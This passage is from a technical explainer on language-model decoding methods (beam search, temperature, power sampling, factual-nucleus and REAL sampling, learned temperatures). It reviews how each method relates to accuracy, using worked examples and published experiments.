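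In the two-step tree from the first section, A–A1 has a log-probability of −1.11 and no penalty. B–B1 has a log-probability of −1.02, but its first token adds a penalty of (0.92 − 0.51)², or 0.16, because A was more probable. B–B1 scores higher when λ is below about 0.53, and A–A1 scores higher above that.

Beam search works the same way with sets of texts. At each step, the penalty compares the total surprisal of the n partial texts in the set with the lowest total that any n candidates could have. Beam search returns the exact solution as λ grows without limit.

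Even a weak penalty can rule out an empty translation. In the earlier example, the empty translation's log-probability is 1.5 higher than that of a good thirty-token translation. But its only token has a surprisal of 9.2, while the most probable token at that step has a surprisal of 0.36, and squaring the difference gives a penalty of 78. If each token of the good translation was the most probable one at its step, that translation has no penalty, and a λ of 0.02 is enough to rank it first.

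### Uniform information density

Meister and colleagues connect this penalty to a theory from cognitive science, the uniform information density hypothesis. It holds that when speakers can express a message in several ways, they prefer the one that spreads the information more evenly. Their example is the question "How big is the family (that) you cook for?" Without "that", "you" both marks the start of a relative clause and gives part of its content. Including "that" spreads this information over two words.

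The most probable text can have very uneven surprisal, because it may include one very surprising token if all later tokens are highly predictable or the text ends there. Beam search rarely keeps such a token. Meister and colleagues therefore propose that beam search works well because it favours text with evenly spread surprisal, which people also prefer.

They tested this on machine translation by running exact search with the greedy penalty at various strengths λ. As λ rose, BLEU approached the score of well-tuned beam search, and the surprisals within each sentence varied less. They report a strong inverse relationship between BLEU and the standard deviation of the surprisals.

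They also tried four other penalties: the variance of the surprisals, the squared differences between neighbouring surprisals, the largest surprisal, and the sum of the squared surprisals. On 1,000 sentences from an English–French news test, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU with a beam of 5 to 14.7 with a beam of 500. The methods that used penalties or length normalisation all scored between 35.1 and 36.4 with a beam of 500.

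### Explanation or new description?

The mathematical result doesn't show that evenness matters. Any penalty that is zero for the greedy text and positive for all others would give the same result, such as one point for each token that wasn't the most probable. Surprisal can also be uneven in the greedy text. If the top token has probability 0.99 at one step and 0.05 at the next, the surprisals are 0.01 and 3.0, and the penalty is still zero.

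The experiments are better evidence, but they support a narrower claim. The variance and neighbour penalties measure evenness most directly, but they did worst. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because neither also penalises high surprisal. Taken literally, their variance formula gives an empty translation no penalty, since it has only one surprisal value, which can't vary. Length normalisation, which is unrelated to evenness, also prevented most of the damage from wide beams. The relationship between evenness and BLEU is hard to interpret too, because raising λ removes the very short translations, and removing them would improve both.

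A later experiment by Jinnai and colleagues partly separates the two. When their search looked a few tokens ahead, BLEU rose although the surprisals became less even. The number of tokens it looked ahead had little correlation with output length (0.12), whereas wider beams clearly shortened the output (−0.92). They conclude that neither evenness nor search error alone explains translation quality, and suggest that looking two tokens ahead happened to balance them best. The test is small, so it gives only weak support for that balance, but it is evidence that evenness is not the whole explanation.

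The penalty probably explains how beam search avoids the empty translation, since one very surprising token is enough to exclude it, but it doesn't explain why the remaining text is good.

The uniform information density hypothesis gives little reason to expect true output, because it compares different ways of expressing the same message. Meister and colleagues argue that translation roughly fits this assumption, since all probable translations of a sentence convey similar information. When a model answers a question without a source text, the candidates may be different claims, and a false claim may well have more even surprisals than a true one.

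### Temperature as a balance of score and spread

For sampling, the implied objective is easier to derive. Ji and colleagues, in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, treat each step as a choice of a whole distribution q over tokens, from which the decoder then draws. ("Probability simplex" is the mathematical name for the set of all such distributions.) Temperature sampling chooses the q that maximises

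Σᵢ q(i) uᵢ + T × H(q)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and H(q) = −Σᵢ q(i) log q(i) is the entropy, which measures how widely q spreads its probability. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so subtract η(Σᵢ q(i) − 1) from the objective, where η is a constant still to be found.
2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(i) is zero: uᵢ − T(log q(i) + 1) − η = 0.
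3. Solving for q(i) gives a constant times exp(uᵢ/T). Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the softmax formula with temperature T.

For the bridge example, we can use the log-probabilities as logits. The table compares three distributions at T = 0.5.

| Distribution | Expected score | Entropy | Score + 0.5 × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −1.17 | 0.98 | −0.68 |
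| Plain sampling | −1.92 | 1.92 | −0.96 |

The tempered distribution has the highest total of score and temperature-weighted entropy. Greedy decoding has the best score but no entropy, and plain sampling's extra entropy doesn't make up for its lower score. At T = 0, the entropy term disappears and greedy decoding is the best choice. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes the softmax distribution as the solution of a free-energy principle. Physicists use a similar balance of energy and entropy to describe matter at a given temperature.

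This decoder can never give a token zero probability. The slope of the entropy is infinite at zero, so moving a tiny amount of probability to an excluded token always improves the objective. Top-k and nucleus sampling therefore need a further rule that limits which tokens q can assign probability to. Within that limit they maximise the same objective, and the solution is again softmax, renormalised over the allowed tokens.

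Sparsemax can remove tokens without such a rule because it replaces the entropy with a penalty on the squared probabilities, (λ/2) Σ q(i)². Ji and colleagues derive this older method as another special case. In the bridge example, sparsemax with λ = 1 gives 1932 a probability of 0.735, 1931 a probability of 0.265, and every other token zero.

### What truncation keeps

The objective can also be written as a distance. If p is the tempered distribution over all tokens, then

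Σᵢ q(i) uᵢ + T × H(q) = constant − T × KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. Maximising the objective means getting as close to p as the rules allow. If q may use only a set of tokens with a total probability of c under p, the closest choice is to divide each of their probabilities by c, which is what truncation does. The remaining distance is −log c. In the bridge example it is 0.11 for nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 0.43 for top-k sampling with k = 2.

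This holds only for distance in that direction. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if the decoder excludes any token to which the model assigns nonzero probability. A truncated sampler's distribution can therefore be as close as possible to the model's by one measure and infinitely far from it by the other. Similarly, human readers liked the text from truncated samplers, but these samplers scored nearly zero on HUSE.

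It also holds only for a single step. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) distinguishes between rescaling the probabilities at every step and rescaling them once over all allowed texts. Suppose the model gives two texts the same probability. The nucleus keeps 0.90 of the probability at one step of the first text, 0.99 at one step of the second, and all of it at every other step. Rescaling at each step makes the first text 10% more probable than the second, only because the decoder removed more probability from the alternatives to the first.

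### New decoders from new penalties

Ji and colleagues used their framework to design a decoder for applications that draw several answers to the same question. Their Best-of-K objective adds a reward for each token's chance of appearing at least once in K draws,

1 − (1 − q(v))ᴷ

and a penalty for moving too far from the model's distribution. With K = 8, a token with a probability of 0.25 already has a 90% chance of appearing, while one with a probability of 0.05 has only 34%. Adding probability to the second therefore gains more. The formula has no simple solution, so the decoder improves q over a few rounds at each token.

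At a temperature of 0.9, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, from 53.0% to 71.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Top-k sampling reached 56.2%. The gain is large partly because 0.9 is a poor temperature for this task. In another study, described below, the same model reached 69.0% at a temperature of 0.25 with no new decoder. As in the min-p dispute, a method that improves results at a high temperature may be little better than lowering the temperature.

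Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, turned the framework into a software library that lets users combine penalties. They report that some combinations offer trade-offs between single-answer quality, success over several attempts and diversity that no single penalty achieved. The components are the model's scores, entropy, distance from the model's distribution and coverage of tokens. The library deliberately uses no outside check, so none of these measures whether a claim is true.

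### Tempering each token or the whole text

Temperature 0.5 squares the probability of every token and rescales at each step. A decoder could instead square the probability of every complete text and rescale once. In general, it would sample texts from

π(x) = P(x)^α / Σ P(x′)^α, summed over all possible texts x′

with α = 1/T. This is called the power distribution. It maximises the expected log-probability of the text plus T times the entropy over whole texts, which is the temperature objective with texts in place of tokens. The two methods give different results in the two-step tree:

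| Text | Original | Each token at T = 0.5 | Whole text at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–A1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| A–A2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| B–B1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| B–B2 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Unlike tempering each token, tempering the whole text keeps B–B1 first and strengthens its lead. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that the two are the same. Tempering each token, known as low-temperature sampling, adds up the probabilities of all the texts that start with a given token and then raises the sum to the power α. Tempering the whole text, which produces the power distribution, raises each text's probability to α before adding them up.

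Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show exactly what separates them. The power distribution gives a next token v a weight of

P(v)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ P(continuation | v)^α

and the sum covers every way the text could continue after v. Without ζ, this would be ordinary low-temperature sampling. In the tree, ζ is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 for A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for B. The factor is higher for B because nearly all the probability after B lies on one continuation.

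They illustrate this with a model that has to compute 2 + 2. It starts by guessing with a probability of 0.6 and is then right 55% of the time. It starts by planning with a probability of 0.4 and is then right 95% of the time. Overall, the original model is right 71% of the time. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling starts by guessing about 84% of the time and is right 74% of the time. The power distribution makes planning more likely than guessing and is right 86% of the time.

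The advantage depends on the plan having only one possible wording. Suppose there are ten equally probable wordings, each leading to the right answer 95% of the time. Each complete text with the right answer then has a probability of 0.038 instead of 0.38, which becomes negligible when raised to the fourth power. Sampling from the power distribution now almost always produces a guess and gives the right answer in only 69% of cases, slightly less often than the original model. Ordinary low-temperature sampling still reaches 74%. The factor ζ therefore gives more weight to predictable continuations, which helps with reasoning only if correct reasoning is more predictable than incorrect reasoning.

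### Does power sampling improve accuracy?

Nobody can sample directly from the power distribution, because the sum in its formula runs over too many texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics:

1. Generate the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and generate everything after it again.
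3. Compare the two versions. Accept the new one with a probability that depends on the ratio of their probabilities raised to the power α, corrected for how easily the generator produces each version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then continue with the next block of 192 tokens.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at α = 4. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, and the models in the GRPO column were further trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The version of the science test GPQA used here has 198 questions.

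| Model and test | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

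On MATH500, most of the gain over plain sampling came from the low temperature alone. Power sampling added another three to eight points but generated nearly nine times as many tokens. On GPQA, the 1.5-point difference for Qwen2.5-7B is three questions. Karan and Du found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate α of 4, and note that maximising probability outright isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

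Later methods reduced the computation needed. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by trying out eight short continuations for each of the eight most probable next tokens. They report accuracy at least as good as that of Karan and Du's method and up to ten times the speed. In one of their tests, however, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 43.0% on GPQA at a low temperature of 0.25 but only 36.4% with their power sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many texts in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones, and claims speeds up to 17.6 times that of Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain, so their sampler concentrates its computation there.

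Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether any of these gains come from the power distribution. Their *Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* finds that the samplers don't reach that distribution with a realistic amount of computing. As α grows, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler rarely accepts a new version unless it is more probable than the current one. In a test of Power-SMC with 64 parallel texts, the weight concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and by the end all 64 traced back to six distinct openings.

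Talwar and colleagues largely reproduced the gains of Power-SMC with a much simpler method. It generates several texts at a low temperature and, at regular intervals, replaces the less probable ones with copies of the most probable. This is close to beam search, except that it extends the texts by sampling. They also trained a model to match the power distribution, and it got much closer to that target than the samplers did. However, its gains over low temperature were noisy and appeared only when the original model was already reasonably suited to the task. These results are fairly strong evidence that the power distribution is not the source of the improvement, though the study covered only three models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and two benchmarks.

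Concentrating probability can also make the final answer worse when a program draws several answers and takes a majority vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) tested this with eight samples per question in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Power sampling with α = 4 made the final answers worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Their explanation is that a correct answer may have several moderately probable solutions, while a wrong answer has a single very probable one. Power sampling makes the single solution more probable and the others less so, as in the example with ten ways to write out the plan.

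They also found that the same α changes some problems much more than others. For α close to 1, the distance between the power distribution and the original is about

(α − 1)²/2 × Var(log P)

where the variance is over the model's answers to that problem. If those answers have similar probabilities, little changes. If they differ widely, the same α can leave almost all the probability on a few.

### Which decoder suits which loss

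Whether a decoder is a good choice depends on the penalty for each mistake, which statisticians call the loss. If every wrong answer loses one point and the model's probabilities are right, sampling can't do better on average than choosing the most probable answer, as in the bridge example.

Sampling is best for losses that score the whole distribution of outputs, such as log loss. Log loss is −log q(x), where x is what occurs and q(x) is the probability that the decoder gave it. On average, it is lowest when q matches the real frequencies. The table lists the losses for which each decoder is best. The entries for greedy decoding and exact search assume that the model ranks the right option first.

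| Decoder | Implied objective | Loss for which it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Highest score at each step | One point per wrong token, given the tokens before it |
| Exact search | Highest log-probability of the text | One point for any text except the right one, however similar |
| Beam search | Log-probability minus a very strong penalty for leaving the most probable partial texts | No simple one |
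| Plain sampling | Expected score plus entropy | Log loss, if the model's probabilities match real frequencies |
| Temperature T | Expected score plus T × entropy | Log loss, if the tempered probabilities match real frequencies |
| Top-k and nucleus sampling | The same, over the allowed tokens only | Log loss, if the excluded tokens never occur and the others keep their proportions |
| Power sampling | Expected log-probability of the text plus T × entropy over texts | Log loss on whole texts, if their tempered probabilities match real frequencies |

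None of these losses depends on whether the output is true. To relate them to accuracy, we have to assume that the model is calibrated for claims, meaning that its probabilities match how often the claims are true. Choosing the most probable claim then gives the highest expected accuracy. Greedy decoding does this when each claim is a single token, as with the year of the bridge. For longer answers, a decoder would first have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each claim, which none of the decoders in the table does. Expected-utility decoding, described in a later section, comes closer.

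Greedy decoding does not need full calibration, because it only needs the true claim to rank first. Power sampling relies on a similar assumption about ranking. A follow-up to Karan and Du's work with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states that more probable continuations of a prompt tend to be correct more often. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) cites evidence for this but adds that the gains depend on the model and the task. In the older translation systems, the assumption failed badly at the top of the ranking, because the most probable output was often the empty translation.

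A model can also perfectly match how often people write each claim and still be wrong. If six out of ten web pages say that the bridge opened in 1932 and four give the true year, 1931, a model that fits those pages perfectly gives 1932 a probability of 0.6. Plain sampling then produces the false year 60% of the time, and greedy decoding produces it every time.

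## Sampling schedules designed for accuracy, 2022 to 2026

None of the decoders described so far has a term for truth in its objective. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried to improve accuracy indirectly, by reducing randomness at the points in each sentence where they expected it to do the most harm. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, samples throughout the sentence. Delayed beam search, an earlier method based on a similar idea, samples only the first token of each sentence.

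### The FactualityPrompts test

To measure accuracy, they built a test named FactualityPrompts, which other researchers have since used. It contains 8,000 true and 8,000 false sentences, about ten tokens long on average. They come from FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. One true prompt credits Michael Jordan with helping to popularise the NBA, and one false prompt calls the sitcom *Modern Family* purely Dutch. The test has four steps:

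1. The model continues each prompt.
2. A filter removes text that makes no checkable claim. It drops anything that contains no names, uses a first-person pronoun or asks a question.
3. A program fetches the Wikipedia page that FEVER links to the prompt. It also picks the two sentences on the page that most resemble the continuation, one by shared words and one with a neural network that compares meanings.
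4. Two measures compare the continuation with this material.

The first measure, entity error, looks at named entities, such as people, places and dates:

entity error = entities that are not on the page / all entities in the continuation

The second, the entailment ratio, is the share of continuations that follow from the selected sentences, as judged by a network trained for the task. A continuation that the sentences neither support nor contradict doesn't count as entailed. If the page for the bridge gives 1931 and the output gives 1932, the year is an entity error, unless 1932 appears elsewhere on the page.

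Lee and colleagues compared both measures with human judgements of 200 continuations. One of the researchers checked each continuation against Wikipedia, and these labels correlated at 0.81 with the entailment ratio and −0.77 with entity error. When the labels came from a majority vote of this researcher and two crowd workers, the correlations fell to 0.47 and −0.46. The crowd workers may have been less careful, but the higher correlations come from the labels of one person who knew the project well.

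### Greedy decoding against nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues tested greedy decoding and nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) on five models trained on the same text. The table gives percentages for the true prompts. Repetition is the share of continuations that end in a loop.

| Parameters | Entity error, greedy | Entity error, nucleus | Entailment, greedy | Entailment, nucleus | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, nucleus |
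|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6 | 63.7 | 8.4 | 0.9 | 59.1 | 0.6 |
| 357 million | 43.0 | 56.7 | 14.3 | 2.0 | 45.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9 | 52.4 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 33.1 | 0.2 |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1 | 40.6 | 22.8 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 0.1 |
| 530 billion | 20.9 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 11.8 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

Greedy decoding produced fewer entity errors than nucleus sampling at every model size, and the gap stayed at about 12.5 points for the three largest models. The 8.3-billion-parameter model made fewer entity errors with greedy decoding than a model 64 times its size did with nucleus sampling. But greedy texts were more repetitive, and even at 530 billion parameters, 15.9% of them ended in a loop, compared with 0.1% of the sampled texts.

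False prompts led to more errors, raising entity error under nucleus sampling by 4 points for the smallest model and 7 for the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the prompt better and so imitate its falsehood more closely. For example, greedy decoding continued the prompt about *Modern Family* with the claim that it was the first Dutch series made in HD.

### How factual-nucleus sampling works

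Their hypothesis is that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. At the start, almost any grammatical opening can still lead to a true statement. As the sentence grows, fewer and fewer words can complete it truthfully. The method therefore lowers the nucleus threshold with each token:

p_t = max( ω, p × λ^(t−1) )

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting threshold, λ sets how quickly the threshold shrinks, and ω is its minimum. After each full stop, t returns to 1.

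With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the thresholds for the first eleven tokens are 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53, 0.48, 0.43, 0.39, 0.35 and 0.31. The formula would give 0.28 at the twelfth token, so the threshold is the floor of 0.3 from there until the sentence ends.

Suppose the model itself writes "The bridge opened in" and must then choose a year. The year is the fifth token, where the threshold is 0.59, so the nucleus contains only 1932 and 1931. The probability of 1932 rises to 0.62, compared with 0.44 at a constant p of 0.9. If the model's probabilities match real frequencies, the chosen year is right 34% of the time, compared with the 28% for nucleus sampling and 40% for greedy decoding calculated in the first section.

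If the year came at the twelfth token or later, only 1932 would remain. At a floor of 0.3, the decoder always picks the top token when that token has a probability of at least 0.3. This probably happens often, since *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) found that nucleus sampling often had only one token to choose from, even at higher values of p. Decoding is therefore nearly greedy by the end of a long sentence.

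### What each part contributes

Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Diversity in the table is the number of distinct four-token sequences among ten continuations of the same prompt, relative to their length. All results are for true prompts, with p starting at 0.9.

| Decoder | Entity error | Entailment | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
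| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Decay only, λ = 0.9 | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay only, λ = 0.5 | 39.9% | 13.0% | 0.08 | 33.1% |
| Decay and reset, λ = 0.9 | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| Decay and reset, λ = 0.5 | 39.3% | 12.8% | 0.34 | 17.8% |
| All parts, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| All parts, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
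| All parts, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.2 | 41.7% | 9.9% | 0.52 | 8.6% |
| All parts, λ = 0.5, ω = 0.3 | 41.0% | 12.2% | 0.47 | 13.0% |
| All parts, λ = 0.5, ω = 0.2 | 39.3% | 12.8% | 0.38 | 16.1% |

The decay produces almost all of the gain in accuracy, but with decay alone, repetition is nearly as common as with greedy decoding. With λ = 0.9, resetting the threshold at each sentence cuts repetition from 30.7% to 10.3%, and a floor of 0.3 cuts it to 7.1%. That setting keeps about four fifths of greedy decoding's advantage over ordinary nucleus sampling in entity error, and its output is eleven times as diverse as greedy decoding's. It still produces far more repetition than ordinary nucleus sampling.

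The reset seems to reduce accuracy very little, but the test could hardly have detected a reduction. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *REAL Sampling* that the FactualityPrompts code checks only the first sentence after the prompt. If that code produced the table, a reset at the second sentence couldn't have affected the two accuracy columns, and the small differences there are mostly noise. Chang, Peng and colleagues later checked three sentences for the decoders in their own study and found similar trends.

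Lee and colleagues compared factual-nucleus sampling with the simpler option of lowering p for the whole text, using six constant values from 0.9 down to 0.3. Factual-nucleus sampling made fewer entity errors at the same level of diversity or repetition. This is their best evidence that where the randomness occurs matters as well as how much there is. A reversed schedule, with a low threshold early and a high one late, would have tested this more directly, but they didn't include one.

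The advantage was less general when Chang, Peng and colleagues repeated the test with Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They combined the test's measures into one score for factuality and one for diversity. Factual-nucleus sampling beat nucleus sampling at the low-diversity end, and top-k sampling beat nucleus sampling at the high-diversity end.

Lee and colleagues also report that the method doesn't harm fluency, citing a perplexity of 3.8 for its output, compared with 10.9 for nucleus sampling and 1.9 for greedy decoding. This is doubtful evidence of quality, because text that repeats itself also has low perplexity, and the method's output is closer in perplexity to greedy text than to nucleus text.

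### Doubts about the test and the rule

Entity error doesn't measure whether a sentence is true of the entities it names. After a prompt that falsely described Michael Jordan as inactive in the 1980s and 90s, greedy decoding repeated that the Chicago Bulls were inactive in those decades. The team and the decades presumably appear on Jordan's page, so this false sentence would score well. The metric also counts a true detail as an error if the page omits it.

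The entailment ratio is stricter, but it gives higher scores to text that restates what an encyclopedia article is likely to contain. Both measures may therefore favour safe, familiar statements, which greedy decoding tends to produce. In the earlier study by Massarelli and colleagues, human annotators found a much smaller advantage for greedy decoding than an automatic checker did.

The schedule also relies on facts coming late in a sentence. The year is the second token in "In 1932 the bridge opened". With the same probabilities as before, a threshold of 0.81 keeps all four years, as ordinary nucleus sampling does. One of the paper's own samples starts a sentence with "In 1993". A one-word answer to a question gets no protection, because the token that matters is the first one, which is sampled before the threshold falls. Abbreviations could also cause problems, because the method treats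 any full stop as the end of a sentence. The stop in "Dr." would reset the threshold to 0.9 just before a surname.

Chang, Peng and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail in some languages and in program code. *Control the Temperature* (2025) cites a finding that the difficult tokens in code tend to come at the beginning of a block, where this schedule would allow the most randomness.

The original test and the retest both used base models, which continue text and have no training as assistants. The results are therefore weak evidence about chat assistants, which usually have to answer a question and may do so in a few words.

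Some errors remain even without any randomness. Lee and colleagues looked at the greedy output of their largest model and found two notable types:

- Mix-ups between similar entities. The model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books.
- Invented facts, such as that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister.

These are model errors, and reducing randomness can't remove them. The paper also uses the Witwer sentence as an example of why randomness is harmful late in a sentence. But greedy decoding produced that sentence, so the schedule would probably not have prevented it.

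Lee and colleagues therefore changed the training too. They put the page title in front of every Wikipedia sentence, so that "he" or "she" had a clear reference, and trained the model only on the second half of each sentence. For the largest model, these changes reduced entity error under ordinary nucleus sampling from 33.3% to 18.3%. Adding factual-nucleus sampling reduced it further, to 14.5%. The new training accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement. More training on Wikipedia without these changes had hardly helped the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

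### Randomness guided by a document

If the user supplies a document, a decoder can use it to identify where random sampling is likely to cause errors. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) found that a higher temperature or top-p value made replies more varied but clearly less faithful to their source. In *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling* (2023), Chang, Reitter and colleagues proposed varying the temperature by token according to how relevant the source is.

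The notes to the *kl guided sampling* code describe running the model twice in parallel, once with the document in its input and once without. The decoder compares the two next-token distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. If they are similar, the document has little effect on the next token and some randomness is harmless. If they differ greatly, the choice of token depends on the document and the temperature should be low.

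For example, if a document dates the bridge to 1931, that year would have a high probability in one run, while 1932 would still be more likely in the other. A low temperature would then make 1931 nearly certain. This improves faithfulness to the document, but not necessarily accuracy. The second run also adds computation.

### Randomness guided by the model's uncertainty

Without a document, the decoder can set the temperature using the entropy of the model's own distribution. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) mentions this method as one alternative to a fixed temperature. The paper measures how firmly a model has stored a fact, partly by finding the temperature at which the model's confidence in the answer collapses.

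However, entropy can be high either because the model hasn't learned a fact or because many continuations are equally good. After "The film's screenwriter was", for example, the model may spread its probability over many names. At the start of a new sentence, it may spread it just as widely over possible openings. The decoder should limit randomness in the first case and allow more in the second, but the two distributions can look alike.

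Chang, Peng and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models usually have lower entropy, especially when the answer is a fact they have learned. If entropy stays high as models grow, the next token is probably open by nature. Their method, REAL sampling, works as follows:

1. Run seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same text and record each one's entropy at every token.
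2. Train a small network to predict how entropy falls with model size after any given text.
3. Extend the predicted curve to an infinitely large model. The entropy there estimates the uncertainty that no model could remove.
4. Subtract this from the predicted entropy of the model in use. The difference, d, estimates how much of its uncertainty is ignorance.
5. Set the nucleus threshold to p = exp(−d/T), where T controls how strongly d matters.

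In the bridge example, the entropy is 1.92. A bridge opens only once, so the ideal entropy is zero and d is 1.92. With T = 2, the threshold is 0.38 and only 1932 remains. If the same entropy came from a free choice among sentence openings, d would be zero and the threshold would be 1, which keeps every token.

The small network can't determine how many screenwriters each film had, but according to Chang, Peng and colleagues, it can learn that uncertainty should be high at the start of a clause and low where a specific name has to follow. It learns from data roughly what Lee and colleagues assumed about position. A simpler rule that lowered p whenever the model's own entropy was high did worse.

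REAL sampling scored better than nucleus sampling on the automatic measures at every level of diversity, but the human ratings were less clear. Crowd workers compared continuations of 100 true prompts, with two ratings for each. The table also includes contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which a large model assigns a higher probability than a small one does. The percentages are for factuality only.

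| Comparison | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL against nucleus, p = 0.6 | 26 | 53.5 | 20.5 |
| Contrastive against nucleus | 31 | 49.5 | 19.5 |
| REAL and contrastive against nucleus | 35.5 | 43 | 21.5 |
| REAL and contrastive against contrastive alone | 23.5 | 53.5 | 23 |

Chang, Peng and colleagues report a significant gain in factuality over nucleus sampling only for the two methods that include contrastive decoding. Adding REAL sampling to contrastive decoding barely changed the ratings. With 100 prompts and limited agreement between raters, the test could have missed a small benefit, but the results suggest that changing the token scores helped more than changing the randomness.

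Layer-contrastive decoding also changes the scores, but it needs only one model. The best-known version is DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and DoLa takes next-token probabilities from an earlier layer as well as the last one. It then favours tokens whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the last, on the theory that later layers contribute more factual knowledge. If 1932 has a probability of 0.40 at both layers while 1931 rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the comparison favours 1931. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on five medical tasks with 100 samples each. With the best model for each task, DoLa scored slightly below greedy decoding on four tasks and slightly above it on summarisation. The scores measure similarity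 to reference texts, so they are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

Even a good estimate of uncertainty doesn't reliably identify errors. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that correct solutions to hard problems from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, did not necessarily have low entropy. A decoder that avoids uncertain steps could therefore miss the right solution.

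### Learned temperatures

Instead of designing a rule, researchers can train a network to choose the temperature. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, added a small network to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with assistant training. It reads the model's internal state and picks one of several temperatures, usually from 0 to 1, either once per reply or again for every token. They trained it in three steps and left the language model itself unchanged:

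1. Generate several replies to a prompt, drawing the temperatures at random from the network's current choices.
2. Score the replies with a reward model, a network that rates quality, or by checking the answer if the prompt is a mathematics problem.
3. Make the temperatures behind the best reply more likely and those behind the worst reply less likely.

The network learned to set low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories. It set the temperature to 0 for a prompt asking for the capital of Guinea-Bissau. On a mixture of mathematics, stories and general instructions, it performed better on average than any fixed temperature.

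It didn't find more correct answers than greedy decoding on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The version that chose one temperature per reply scored 81.59%, the same as greedy decoding, and the version that chose a temperature for every token scored about one point lower. When only correctness counted, the best the network could do was learn greedy decoding.

In another experiment, the model had to write a story in which every sentence began with "Ab", and the resulting schedule was the opposite of Lee and colleagues'. The network set an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of each sentence and 0.55 for the others, because only the first token could break the rule. The best place for randomness therefore depends on the task.

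Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, trained two small networks to set both temperature and p at every token. Their method, AutoDeco, learned from correct solutions to mathematics problems by adjusting the settings so that the tokens of those solutions became more probable. Ordinary nucleus sampling was an obstacle, because its sudden cut-off gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. During training, they therefore replaced the cut-off with a gradual one that multiplies a token's probability by

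exp( −α × max(0, c − p) )

where c is the total probability of all tokens up to and including that one. With α = 30, a token 0.1 beyond the threshold keeps about 5% of its probability.

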